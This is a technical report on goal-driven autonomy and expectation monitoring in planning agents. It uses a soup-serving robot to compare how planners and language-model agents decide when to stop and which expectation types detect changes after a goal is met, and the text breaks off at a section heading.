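# Goal-driven autonomy and expectation monitoring as a model for vigilance after a goal is achieved

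## Why a robot planner stops when its goal is met

Goal-driven autonomy (GDA) is a design for AI agents that carry out plans in a world that can change. The agent predicts what it should observe as its plan unfolds, compares this with what it does observe, explains any mismatch, and formulates and selects new goals in response. GDA is part of goal reasoning, the study of agents that form, select, change and drop their own goals while acting. In *Goal Reasoning*, Aha (2018) dates the model to work he published with Molineaux and Klenk in 2010. He also describes a GDA-based agent for unmanned underwater vehicles, which can be out of contact with their operators for weeks.

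Trouble can start after a household robot has finished what someone asked for. Many current robots rely on a language-model planner, in which a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) chooses the next high-level action. These planners usually stop observing once they mark the task complete. Planners did this long before language models because of how planning research defines a goal.

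### A plan for hot soup

In automated planning, a state is a set of facts that describes the world at a given moment. For example, a robot might have to serve soup. At the start, the soup is in a pan, the pan is on the burner, and the kitchen towel is well away from the burner, so the state includes in(soup,pan), pan-on(burner) and towel-away(burner). The state does not include lit(burner), and by the usual convention a missing fact is false, so the burner is off.

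An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. The robot has four:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn on burner | towel-away(burner) | lit(burner) | – |
| heat soup | lit(burner), pan-on(burner), in(soup,pan) | hot(soup) | – |
| pour soup into bowl | in(soup,pan) | in(soup,bowl) | in(soup,pan) |
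| place bowl on table | in(soup,bowl) | on-table(bowl) | – |

The goal is also a set of facts: hot(soup), in(soup,bowl) and on-table(bowl). A plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out and the last state contains every goal fact. In symbols, a plan π is a solution when g ⊆ γ(s₀, π), where g is the set of goal facts, s₀ is the initial state and γ(s₀, π) is the state that results from carrying out π from s₀.

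After the robot carries out the four actions in the table's order, all three goal facts hold, which is all that a complete plan requires. The final state also contains lit(burner), which the first action added and no later action removed, but the goal does not include the state of the burner, so this fact does not affect whether the plan is complete. Action costs make the problem worse. If the robot had a fifth action, turn off burner, a plan ending with it would also reach the goal, but at one unit per action it would cost 5 instead of 4. A planner that minimizes cost would therefore always leave the burner lit.

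This style of description goes back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem solver for the robot research at SRI in California. It gave each action a precondition formula, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. The program then searched for a sequence of actions leading to a "world model" that satisfied the goal. To keep the search manageable, Nilsson and Fikes assumed that any fact not on an action's add or delete list stays the same. Otherwise, each time the robot moved, the program might have had to prove that a box was still in the same place.

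Classical planning assumes that the world changes only when the agent acts. This is a sensible way to save computation during search, but it has the odd implication that the state at the end of a plan lasts forever. Once the robot has put the bowl on the table, for example, the bowl stays there. Under this assumption, the robot would learn nothing by continuing to look, so it is correct to stop when it meets its goal.

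The planner also tests the goal in its world model, not in the kitchen. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish applying an action to a world model, which happens during planning, from running the routine that moves the robot. In the classical formulation, according to Aha, the agent does not monitor the plan's execution and cannot change its goal. Many later systems observe the world after each action and plan again if the remaining steps would no longer work. But such a system typically tests the goal first after each observation and returns success if the goal holds, so the robot still stops watching once it reaches the goal.

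All of this concerns achievement goals. An achievement goal is a condition the agent has to make true once, and the planner counts it as done as soon as it holds. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on initial states and goals, defines it as a proposition that must be true in the final state, as opposed to a maintenance goal, which must be true in every state the agent passes through. For example, "Serve me some hot soup", read literally, is an achievement goal.

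### How a language-model planner stops

A language-model planner often works from an instruction in plain English, with no formal goal to test. It still needs some way to end.

A robot planner can stop by choosing a special action that means "finished". SayCan, an early system from Google's robotics group, worked this way (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*). It gave a mobile robot a set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". At every step, the system scored each skill by multiplying two probabilities. A language model estimated the probability that the description was the right next step, given the instruction and the skills already chosen. A learned value function estimated the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. The robot executed the highest-scoring skill, and the process repeated until "done" scored highest.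 The language model's estimate depended only on text, so the decision to stop probably depended in large part on whether the list of steps read like a finished one.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) interleaved written reasoning with actions and observations. In its question-answering tasks, the model ended each task with the action finish[answer].

Robot planners still signal the end of a plan in much the same way, though the models have changed a great deal since then. In its SayCan-style setting, *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention* (2025) requires every plan to end with "done()". In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had recent models write and revise programs for a simulated two-armed robot. The agent decides when to call "done", which records its claim to have finished. A hidden verifier then scores the result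 but never returns the verdict to the agent.

Other planners stop because they run out of steps. The prompt in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) asks for a full sequence of actions "ending at task completion". The model replans after a set number of actions or whenever an action fails, and keeps the remaining steps if they would still complete the task. Once the last step succeeds, the planner has no more actions to execute and no trigger to replan.

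Some systems check the result before they stop. In *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (2025), a second language-model agent reviews the execution log and the final state. It ends the process if the goal holds and otherwise sends back corrections. The humanoid system in *HODAgent* (2026) runs a completion review after its planned subtasks, which can accept the task, report that something blocks it, or return one further subtask. A review like this would catch a bowl that never reached the table, but it would miss one that someone knocks off a minute later, because the robot has already finished.

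In other systems, an external check stops the planner. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) let six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini-4 Argon, control a simulated robot arm directly. The models received new camera images after each motion. The prompt told them to confirm that the motion had succeeded before going on, and to call "done" when they had achieved the goal. A success checker that the models could not see tested the goal facts after every control step and ended the episode as soon as those facts held, even if motions were still in the queue.

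One side effect is that a "done" call in this set-up is always wrong, because the model gets another turn only if the checker has just found the task incomplete. Espinola and colleagues therefore score every such call as a failure. Another side effect is that the experiment doesn't cover what a robot should do after it succeeds. For example, one of the ten tasks is to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, and the episode ends in success as soon as the stove is on and the pot is in place, while the stove is still lit.

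Evaluation can penalise a robot for staying after its goal is met. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scores separately whether an agent achieved the goal state and whether it then correctly reported doing so. InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight vision-language model, had the world in the right state at the end of 39.9% of episodes but earned full credit in only 17.4%, in many cases because it never issued a report before its steps ran out. The typical agent in these cases was not being vigilant; it switched on a lamp, for example, then failed to recognise that the task was over and carried on navigating. But an episode without a report scores zero whatever the state of the room, so a model that recognised its success and stayed to monitor the room would get the same score. Some benchmarks don't let the agent decide when to stop. According to the comparison by Chen and colleagues,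 only the evaluator can end an episode in ALFWorld, a text-based household game on which Yao and colleagues tested ReAct.

### After the bowl is on the table

Back in the kitchen, the robot has carried out its four actions and stopped. Four things may now be true:

- **Situation A:** the burner is still lit, because no step turned it off.
- **Situation B:** someone knocks the bowl off the table.
- **Situation C:** someone lays a towel on the lit burner.
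- **Situation D:** the soup cools.

Situation D is harmless, since soup normally cools and people prefer to eat it after it stops scalding them but before it is cold. Only B and D make a goal fact false. In A and C the soup is still hot and in the bowl, and the bowl is still on the table, as the goal requires. A robot that only kept testing its goal facts would therefore respond to B, as it should, but it would also try to reheat the soup whenever it cooled, and it would ignore the towel on the flame.

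The situations also have different origins. The robot caused A itself, and the burner was already lit when the plan ended. B and C (and, strictly, D) are exogenous events, changes in the world that the agent's own actions did not cause. They break the classical assumption that nothing changes unless the agent changes it. A is consistent with that assumption, since a burner could be left on even in an entirely static kitchen.

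The remedies therefore differ. Turning off the burner is a finishing step, an action that belongs in the plan because an earlier action requires it, so a planner can include it before the robot moves. If "not lit(burner)" is added to the goal and the robot is able to turn the burner off, even the cost-minimising planner will produce the five-step plan. Continued watching, by contrast, means observing the world after the plan has ended, in case something needs a response. The robot needs to do this in Situation B because it could not have planned in advance to pick up a bowl that had not yet been dropped.

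Situation C falls partly under both. If the robot had turned the burner off, the towel would have landed on a cooling burner, and most of the danger would have been gone. Good finishing steps therefore leave less to watch for, but they don't help if another pot still needs the flame.

Research on the safety of household agents has so far dealt mostly with the finishing step. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to situation A, in which an agent told to cook some food does so and the simulator judges the task complete while the stove is still on. The framework requires every action to be safe in the state where the agent takes it, and adds a safety condition on the final state. Huang and colleagues also found agents that left the refrigerator open after taking out food. People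 can easily overlook such omissions because closing the door seems too obvious to mention.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. It attaches each safety condition to a risky action, and the condition takes effect either before or after that action. For example, there must be nothing flammable nearby before the robot turns on a burner. Once the burner is on, another condition takes effect, and the robot must turn the burner off later in the plan to satisfy it. Conditions that take effect after the action make up 75.8% of the 388 risks.

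Several models met the "after" conditions more often than the "before" ones. Under the mildest safety reminder, InternVL3-78B met 81.8% of the "after" conditions and 18.3% of the "before" ones. The "after" score measures how reliably a model includes finishing steps, not whether it would keep watching once the plan had ended. Lu and colleagues suggest the gap arises because a model can often work out an "after" condition from the written record of its own actions, whereas a "before" condition depends more on what the cameras show. A list that contains "turn on stove" but no "turn off stove" is visibly unfinished. If they are right, situation A is the one language models are best placed to handle, because the evidence for it is in the text. If a guest knocks over a bowl, the robot's record of its own actions will not show it. IS-Bench cannot test that case because its simulator models only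 the changes the agent causes.

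## The four steps of goal-driven autonomy

In GDA, the planner returns a sequence of actions along with expectations, which are facts the agent predicts will hold at given points and can check against what it observes. A controller sends the actions to the robot one at a time and compares each new observation with the expectation for that point. If they match, the controller continues with the plan. A mismatch, called a discrepancy, triggers explanation, goal formulation and goal selection. The planner then makes a plan for the selected goal, with new expectations.

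### Inputs and outputs

*Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes the model in the notation of automated planning. The environment is a tuple Σ = (S, A, F, γ), where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, F the set of exogenous events, and γ a function giving the states that can follow an action or an event. In classical planning, F is empty.

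The planner receives a problem (M, s, g), where M is the agent's model of the environment, s is the current state and g is the current goal. The model can be incomplete or wrong. The planner returns a list of actions and a list of expectations, one for each action. Each expectation x is a set of constraints that the state should satisfy after the action. For example, when the robot pours the soup, x might contain in(soup,bowl) and hot(soup).

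| Step | Receives | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy detection | expectation x, observed state s | discrepancy d, if there is one |
| Explanation | d, s | hypothesis e about the cause of d |
| Goal formulation | d, e, s | new goals, if the agent needs any |
| Goal selection | new goals, goals already pending | updated pending goals, and the goal that goes to the planner |

In the simplest case, d is the set of expected facts that are missing from the observation, or d = x \ s. If the robot has poured the soup onto the counter, d = {in(soup,bowl)}. If d is empty, the other three steps don't run, so an agent with poor expectations may never use its rules for choosing goals, however good they are.

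Powell and colleagues call the last step goal management, because it can also delete or modify pending goals. GDA does not specify which algorithm carries out each step, and it treats the planner as a black box. Research groups have therefore built quite different GDA agents, using hand-written rules, search, reinforcement learning or stored cases.

### The convoy and the unknown vessel

*Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) illustrates the model with a naval convoy that is delivering equipment when an escort detects an unknown vessel.

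Suppose the plan divides the convoy's route into legs. The agent might expect that at the end of each leg the convoy will have reached the next waypoint and the only ships nearby will be its own. At the end of one leg, it observes an extra ship, which is the discrepancy. The agent then needs a hypothesis about the ship, which might be a fishing boat or hostile. The route is still open in either case, so a system that checked only whether its remaining actions were possible could continue with the plan.

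Dannenhauer and colleagues mention two other options open to a GDA agent. It can abort the mission and send the convoy back to port, or hold the convoy in place and send escorts to identify the contact. If it chooses to identify the contact, it can leave the delivery pending and return to it when the ship turns out to be harmless.

The choice depends on the selection rule, which varies widely between existing agents. ICARUS, a cognitive architecture, gives each goal a priority from zero to ten. MIDCA, another architecture, compares a goal's expected benefit with its expected cost. Dannenhauer and colleagues wanted to keep selection simple because their paper is about expectations, so their agent picks the goal it is closest to achieving. This rule would be bad for the convoy, because an agent a few miles from its destination would ignore the contact and finish the delivery.

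### How GDA differs from replanning

Planning research already had several ways to deal with surprises. In contingency planning, the agent prepares branches for events it can foresee, such as a detour in case a storm closes a strait. In conformant planning, it looks for one plan that will work in every possible situation. Plan repair adapts the remaining actions when the conditions for the next one don't hold. Replanning discards the rest of the plan and makes a new one from the current state.

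In all of these, the convoy's goal is still to deliver the equipment. A GDA agent can change the goal or keep it, so Dannenhauer and colleagues treat replanning as one of its options.

Keeping the goal can be dangerous, as Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga show in a 2013 workshop volume that Aha edited with Cox and Muñoz-Avila. They simulated a car that hits a patch of ice while turning a corner. The first version of the driver kept its goal of following the route. When the car didn't turn as expected, the driver turned the wheel further, and the car crashed into a building. The second version suspended the route goal when the car lost traction and put its safety goals first. It steered in the direction of travel, braked, missed the turn and stopped safely beyond the ice. Then it resumed the route goal and planned a new way to its destination. This is one demonstration in a simple simulator,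 but it shows why a better plan for the same goal may not be enough.

### Where the model came from

Bobrow and his co-authors did most of that work between 2004 and 2006, before GDA had a name. Other parts of the model are older. Dannenhauer and colleagues cite work from 1993 onwards in which an agent checks the preconditions and effects of its actions as it carries out a plan. They also trace GDA to research on introspective agents, which reason about their own reasoning. The most direct influence was a 2007 paper by Cox on an agent that made plans, carried them out and generated its own goals, with expectations and explanation central to how it worked.

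GDA takes its division into a planner, a controller and an environment from an existing account of online planning, which Aha credits to Nau. GDA adds detail to the controller, which in that account mainly carried out the plan and reported its progress. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) combined these parts, named the model and built an agent to test it.

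### ARTUE in the navy simulation

The agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), finds discrepancies by set difference, as in the formula above. It explains them using a truth maintenance system, which tracks the assumptions each conclusion depends on. Experts supply its rules for formulating goals, called principles. Each principle describes a situation, the goal the agent should adopt in it, and how important that goal is. The SHOP2 planner then works out the actions by breaking large tasks into smaller ones.

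Molineaux, Klenk and Aha tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator that the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. They used three scenarios:

- In Scouting, the agent sets out to identify nearby ships. A hidden submarine attacks, and the agent has to find and destroy it.
- In Iceberg, it is transporting cargo when a severe storm comes up. It has to take shelter and rescue people from a sinking ship.
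- In SubHunt, it is looking for a submarine to destroy, and finds that it also has to clear the mines the submarine lays.

They reported that ARTUE performed well and that every component contributed to the result. Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2012) extended the evaluation in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*. According to Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, the tests covered both the navy simulator and Battle of Survival, an open-source strategy game. The goal reasoner did better than both an agent that planned once and an agent that replanned for its initial goal.

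One game scenario shows where the advantage came from. The agent has to escort a unit that gathers resources, and it can't see the enemy until the enemy attacks, when it is too late to bring up defences. An agent that only replans how to bring the resources home has no reason to deploy a defender early, but one that can infer a hidden enemy can adopt defence as a separate goal.

ARTUE depends on someone having written suitable principles, and it has no response to a situation they don't cover. Powell and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence with T-ARTUE, a version that learns which goals to adopt by asking an expert. In their tests, an automatic oracle took the expert's place. They trained T-ARTUE for 30 trials on each of two navy scenarios, repeated the training ten times, and compared its performance with that of ARTUE using expert-written principles. T-ARTUE reached and held 90%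 of ARTUE's performance after five trials in Sub Hunt and 15 in Iceberg. It made an average of 26.9 queries per training run in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg.

The oracle also criticised T-ARTUE's choices after each trial. Without any criticism the agent could fail catastrophically, because its queries gave it no way to correct a wrong early assumption. One of its typical early mistakes was failing to recognise, after rescuing a ship, that the rescue goal was satisfied and that it should head for port.

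### Could a planner do all of this?

Paredes and Ruml doubt that goal reasoning needs its own component, as do McKenney and Ruml (2023) in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*. McKenney and Ruml call the ARTUE result weak evidence for one. ARTUE performed worse without goal reasoning, but this shows only that ARTUE needs it, since a system designed without a separate goal-reasoning component might work better.

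Their alternative is a planner that minimises penalties. The agent has a penalty for each bad event instead of a list of goals. In McKenney and Ruml's test domain, a navy ship protects cargo ships from hidden submarines on a grid. The penalty is 1 for a move, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship and 80 for the loss of one. The agent chooses each move by hindsight optimization. It generates several possible worlds that fit its observations, with submarines in different places, finds the best plan in each, and chooses the move with the lowest average penalty.

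McKenney and Ruml ran it on 200 random seven-by-seven worlds, with four cargo ships and up to three submarines, for 30 time steps. Its ship incurred lower costs than ships that stood still, moved at random, patrolled a fixed route or went to help a cargo ship after an attack. Only a planner that could see every submarine did better. The ship also began to patrol, although nobody had given it that goal.

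I find this persuasive on one point: behaviour that looks like goal reasoning doesn't require a separate module.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the planner works as well as GDA, because it didn't include ARTUE or any other GDA agent. The planner also still relies on expert knowledge, since someone had to set the penalty for losing a cargo ship at 80, much as someone had to write ARTUE's principles. And the ship's task is to protect the convoy for as long as possible, so the planner never finishes. The soup robot does finish, unless someone also assigns a penalty to what can go wrong afterwards.

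The dispute is hard to settle because researchers don't agree on which problems need GDA. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues point out in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* that the field has no common test for when an agent should revise its goal and when it should repair its plan or replan.

### Explaining a surprise by inferring the past

A replanner doesn't need to explain a surprise if it knows the current state. But the agent often can't see all of that state, and the cause of the surprise may be in the part it can't see. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) gives a real example from May 2005, when the operators of NASA's Opportunity rover noticed that it was covering less ground than expected as it crossed a dune on Mars. They couldn't fully observe its surroundings, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and made a plan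 to free it.

The DiscoverHistory algorithm automates this kind of inference. The agent keeps a timeline of its observations, its actions and the events it believes took place. Events follow fixed rules and happen as soon as their preconditions hold, so all the uncertainty comes from facts the agent can't observe. When a new observation contradicts the timeline, the algorithm can change it in three ways:

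- add an event that would account for the change
- remove an event that the agent had assumed, and find a precondition of that event that could have been false
- suppose that a hidden fact was different from the start

Each change can cause new contradictions, so the algorithm repeats the process until none remain. It prefers the history that needs the fewest changes.

For example, a rover tries to drive from location L0 to L1. The agent predicts the event "rover moves", but then observes the rover still at L0. It removes the event from the timeline and looks for a reason why the rover didn't move. The event's preconditions were that the rover was at L0, which the agent had observed, and that L0 had no sand pit, which it had only assumed. The agent concludes that there was a pit at L0, and can now plan to dig the rover out instead of ordering the same move again.

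Molineaux and colleagues compared an agent using DiscoverHistory with a version that replanned after failed predictions but never explained them. They generated 25 random problems in each of two domains. In the first, three rovers each had to reach a destination on a six-by-six grid with hidden sand, pits and wind. The agent that explained failures completed 78.7% of its goals, and the other completed 65.3%. In the second, three satellites had to take eight images despite hidden fuel leaks and other malfunctions. The agent that explained failures completed 76.0% of its goals, and the other completed 52.5%. Both differences were statistically significant.

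Both agents replanned, so the gain comes from explanation. Molineaux and colleagues designed the domains so that hidden facts would trigger events, which favours explanation. When they removed the hidden facts from the rover domain, both agents scored perfectly. The experiment does not test goal formulation or goal selection, because the agent replans for its original tasks and stops when its plan has no actions left.

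### Looking up the response in stored cases

*Goal-Driven Autonomy with Case-Based Reasoning* (Muñoz-Avila, Jaidee and colleagues, 2010) takes a simpler approach. In case-based reasoning, a system handles a new situation by retrieving a similar one from memory. The paper's agent, built for a video game, has two memories, both written by hand. One maps a state and a goal to the state the agent should expect next. The other maps a mismatch with that expectation to a new goal.

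At each step, the agent finds the stored case most similar to its current state and goal, and retrieves the expected next state from it. If the actual next state is different, the agent looks up the difference in the other memory and adopts the goal stored there. As Powell and colleagues describe the algorithm, it chooses a goal directly from the mismatch, without a separate search for the cause.

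This makes the agent fast and easy to inspect, but two surprises that look alike get the same response even if their causes differ. It also moves the agent closer to a lookup table. Aha notes that the agent wouldn't need to reason about goals if designers could list the right goal for every situation in advance. In his view, goal reasoning is for environments too rich for such a list.

### The bowl on the floor

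In situation B, someone knocks the bowl off the table after the robot has served the soup. The robot can respond only if it is observing at that moment, which GDA doesn't guarantee. The planner supplies one expectation per action, so the last expectation describes the state just after the last action. In Dannenhauer and colleagues' algorithm, a GDA agent senses whether its current goals hold, and the algorithm ends if they do. We therefore assume that the robot keeps watching and that its last expectation, including on-table(bowl) and in(soup,bowl), stays in force.

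A minute later, the camera shows the bowl and the soup on the floor. Discrepancy detection returns d = {on-table(bowl), in(soup,bowl)}.

The robot then needs an explanation. A guest may have knocked the bowl while reaching across the table, or the robot may have put it too close to the edge. In the second case, the robot should place the next bowl further in. If the bowl had vanished from the table with no soup on the floor, the likely explanation would be that the guest had picked it up to eat. A robot whose case memory linked "bowl not on table" to "put the bowl back" would then take the bowl from the guest.

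GDA differs from replanning in goal formulation. A replanner would look for a new way to reach hot(soup), in(soup,bowl) and on-table(bowl). But the robot can only pour soup that is in the pan, which it emptied when it served the first bowl, and none of its four actions refills it. No plan exists, so the replanner fails. A GDA agent can formulate goals that were not part of the request, such as cleaning the floor or finding out whether the guest wants more soup.

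In goal selection, the robot would probably put the floor first, since someone could slip, and keep the question about more soup pending. The planner then receives the goal of a clean floor, which it can achieve only if the robot has a mopping action. The robot will have formulated that goal only if its designers or its training gave it a rule connecting spilled soup with a floor that needs cleaning.

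## Five kinds of expectation and what each covers after the last action

The robot could detect the fallen bowl only because its last expectation included on-table(bowl) and in(soup,bowl). Another GDA agent might have finished the same plan with a different expectation, because researchers compute expectations in several ways. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, compare five kinds: immediate, state, informed, goal-regression and Goldilocks expectations. (They also describe a sixth, which concerns the agent's own reasoning.)

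Researchers designed all five kinds of expectation to check a plan while the agent carries it out. But each kind also gives a set of facts that should hold just after the last action, and the agent could keep checking those facts.

### How to compute each kind

Write pre(a) for the preconditions of an action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false. Applying the action to a set of facts s then gives:

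apply(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Take a plan a₁, …, aₙ that starts in state s₀ and achieves the goal g. The five kinds are then:

| Kind | Rule | After the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | the effects of aᵢ and the preconditions of aᵢ₊₁ | the effects of aₙ |
| State | sᵢ = apply(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) | sₙ |
| Informed | effᵢ = apply(effᵢ₋₁, aᵢ), starting from eff₀ = ∅ | effₙ |
| Goal regression | regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ), starting from regₙ = g | g |
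| Goldilocks | goldᵢ₋₁ = (goldᵢ − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ), starting from goldₙ = effₙ | effₙ |

With immediate expectations, the agent checks that its last action worked and that it can take the next one. This method is older than GDA. Some later papers narrow the definition to the preconditions of the next action, so the agent expects nothing once the plan is over, since there is no next action.

State expectations are the most demanding. The agent predicts the whole state after each action, and any difference between the prediction and the observation is a discrepancy, including a fact it didn't expect to see. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues think state expectations are perhaps the most common kind in goal reasoning, and the early GDA papers used them. Many differences don't matter, however. A vehicle may detect mud where it predicted dry ground and start to reconsider its goals, even though the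 mud is nowhere near its route.

Informed expectations contain only the facts that the agent's own actions made true and that no later action undid. To build the set, the agent starts from an empty set instead of the initial state and applies each action to it. *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila, 2015) introduced the idea so that the agent could check the course of the plan so far without checking the complete state.

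Goal regression works backwards from the goal. Just before the last action, the agent needs the preconditions of that action and every goal fact that the action won't supply. Repeating this step back to the start gives, for each point in the plan, the smallest set of facts that the rest of the plan depends on. If any of these facts is false, either some later action is impossible or the goal will not hold at the end.

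Goldilocks expectations are for plans whose goal the agent doesn't know. This can happen with a planner like ARTUE's, which starts from a task such as "serve soup", so nobody has to list the facts that should hold afterwards. In *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains* (2018), Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila started the regression from the informed expectations for the whole plan. They reasoned that the goal must be among the effects of the agent's actions. A language-model planner that works from an English sentence may also have a plan but no list of goal facts.

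The next table applies the formulas to the soup plan. The working is original to this report and does not come from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues.

| Point in the plan | Informed | Goal regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before turning on the burner | nothing | towel-away(burner), pan-on(burner), in(soup,pan) | same as regression |
| Before heating the soup | lit(burner) | lit(burner), pan-on(burner), in(soup,pan) | same as regression |
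| Before pouring | lit(burner), hot(soup) | hot(soup), in(soup,pan) | lit(burner), hot(soup), in(soup,pan) |
| Before placing the bowl | lit(burner), hot(soup), in(soup,bowl) | hot(soup), in(soup,bowl) | same as informed |
| After the last action | lit(burner), hot(soup), in(soup,bowl), on-table(bowl) | hot(soup), in(soup,bowl), on-table(bowl) | same as informed |

The towel appears only in the first row. A robot using regression would check that the towel was out of the way before lighting the burner, but would stop checking as soon as the burner was lit, when a towel becomes dangerous. This is the correct result of the formula, because turning on the burner requires the towel to be away and none of the later actions do.

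### What each kind guarantees when the plan ends

According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, state, informed, regression and Goldilocks expectations guarantee that the goal holds when execution ends, but immediate expectations don't. This means that if the agent reaches the end of its plan without finding a discrepancy, its goal is true in the world and not just in its model. The agent may still find a discrepancy it can't repair, such as soup on the floor.

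This works for most of them. The predicted final state sₙ contains g because the plan is a solution, so an observation that matches sₙ must also contain g. With regression, the final set is g. Informed expectations contain every goal fact that the agent's actions made true.

Immediate expectations offer no such guarantee because the agent forgets each effect after one step unless the next action needs it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to turn on several beacons. After it turns one on and moves to the next, an opponent turns the first one off. An agent using immediate expectations carries on and finishes with that beacon dark. The soup robot could make a similar mistake if someone delayed it for half an hour after it poured the soup. Placing the bowl requires only in(soup,bowl), so the robot would put cold soup on the table and count the task as done.

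The guarantee for informed expectations doesn't cover a goal that was already true at the start. For example, someone might ask the robot to serve the soup and keep the towel away from the burner. The towel is already away, so no action makes that fact true and the informed set never includes it. By the formula in the table, the final Goldilocks set doesn't include it either. Regression handles this case well because its final set is the goal, which now includes keeping the towel away.

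Regression depends on knowing the goal, g. Without it, the agent has to start the regression from an empty set, so it checks nothing after the last action. In Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila's 2018 experiment, an agent had to build a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist set blocks on fire, and each attempt to stack a block had an even chance of knocking the whole tower over. A run failed if the tower was too short or contained a burning block when the agent finished. The planner worked from tasks, so the agent had no explicit goal. Agents using immediate or regression expectations carried out about ten actions and finished without knowing whether the tower was still standing. They failed almost every time, whereas the agent using Goldilocks expectations never failed.

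Informed expectations have the opposite weakness, because they cover what the agent has done but not what it still needs. Dannenhauer and colleagues state that whenever an agent's informed expectations hold, its regression expectations also hold. The soup plan is a counterexample. Once the robot has turned on the burner, its informed set is just lit(burner). If someone then takes the pan away, the informed expectation still holds, but the robot can't heat the soup. The property fails whenever a later action relies on something that was true from the start. This does limited harm in their own algorithm, because the agent also checks each action's preconditions just before taking it.

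Without that extra check, this weakness can make an agent fail often. In *Monitoring Numeric Expectations in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila, 2019), an agent had to build a tower above a certain mass while another actor occasionally took blocks from the supply or the agent's tower. In 100 trials with each kind of expectation, the agent using informed expectations failed 88% of the time because it tried to pick up blocks that were no longer there. The failure rate was 65% with immediate expectations and 43% with regression. It was zero with Goldilocks expectations, which in this paper combine the informed and regression sets.

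The guarantee for informed expectations applies only to an agent that reaches the end of its plan, so these failures don't contradict it. Regression's 43% is harder to explain, because regressing from the required mass should have revealed that blocks were missing from the tower. The likely reason is that the planner again worked from tasks and gave the agent no explicit goal.

All of these guarantees concern the moment when execution ends. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe an agent that puts out a fire, which restarts later while the agent is busy with something else. With informed expectations, the agent won't declare success while the fire is burning. But if the fire restarts a minute after that declaration, the guarantee has already been met and the agent is no longer checking.

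### Testing the sets on the four situations

The table below assumes that the robot keeps checking. It gives the final expectation of each kind for the soup plan and shows whether a robot using that expectation would detect a discrepancy in situations A to D. The entries are again this report's own derivations from the published formulas.

| Kind | Expected facts after the last action | A: burner still lit | B: bowl knocked off | C: towel on burner | D: soup cools |
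|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | on-table(bowl) | no | yes | no | no |
| Goal regression | hot(soup), in(soup,bowl), on-table(bowl) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Informed | the three goal facts and lit(burner) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Goldilocks | the three goal facts and lit(burner) | no | yes | no | yes |
| State | the three goal facts, lit(burner), pan-on(burner) and towel-away(burner) | no | yes | yes | yes |

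The robot can detect the fallen bowl with any of the five kinds of expectation, but immediate expectations work here only because its last action happened to be putting the bowl on the table. If it had finished by turning off the burner, its immediate expectation would cover only the burner, and it would miss the bowl.

Only state expectations reveal the towel, because it was away from the burner in the initial state and no action moved it. The robot would react the same way if someone took the empty pan off the burner to wash it, even though that makes the kitchen safer, because in both cases a predicted fact is now false. If the robot's designers had left towel-away(burner) out of the description of the kitchen, even state expectations would not cover the towel.

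The soup's harmless cooling counts as a discrepancy under every kind of expectation except immediate expectations, because hot(soup) is a goal fact and no action in the model makes it false.

None of the five kinds of expectation lets a robot detect the lit burner as a problem. Informed, Goldilocks and state expectations can also make things worse, because they all include lit(burner) as something that should be true. If a guest turns off the flame, a robot using any of these three will detect a discrepancy. If it responds by restoring the missing fact, it will light the burner again. This risk is most obvious with Goldilocks expectations, because the agent doesn't know its goal and uses its accumulated effects as a substitute. It can't tell that the hot soup was the purpose and the lit burner was just left over from making it.

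A finishing step largely removes this risk. If the robot's plan ends with turning the burner off, the predicted final state has the burner off, so a robot checking state expectations will notice if someone relights it. A robot using informed expectations may miss this, depending on how the model represents the burner. In the add-and-delete form, turning off the burner deletes lit(burner) from the set and adds nothing in its place, so the robot has no expectation that the burner should stay off. A designer can avoid this with a separate fact, off(burner), which the action makes true. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe their beacons this way, with one fact for "activated" and another for "deactivated".

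### Why a predicted hazard causes no discrepancy

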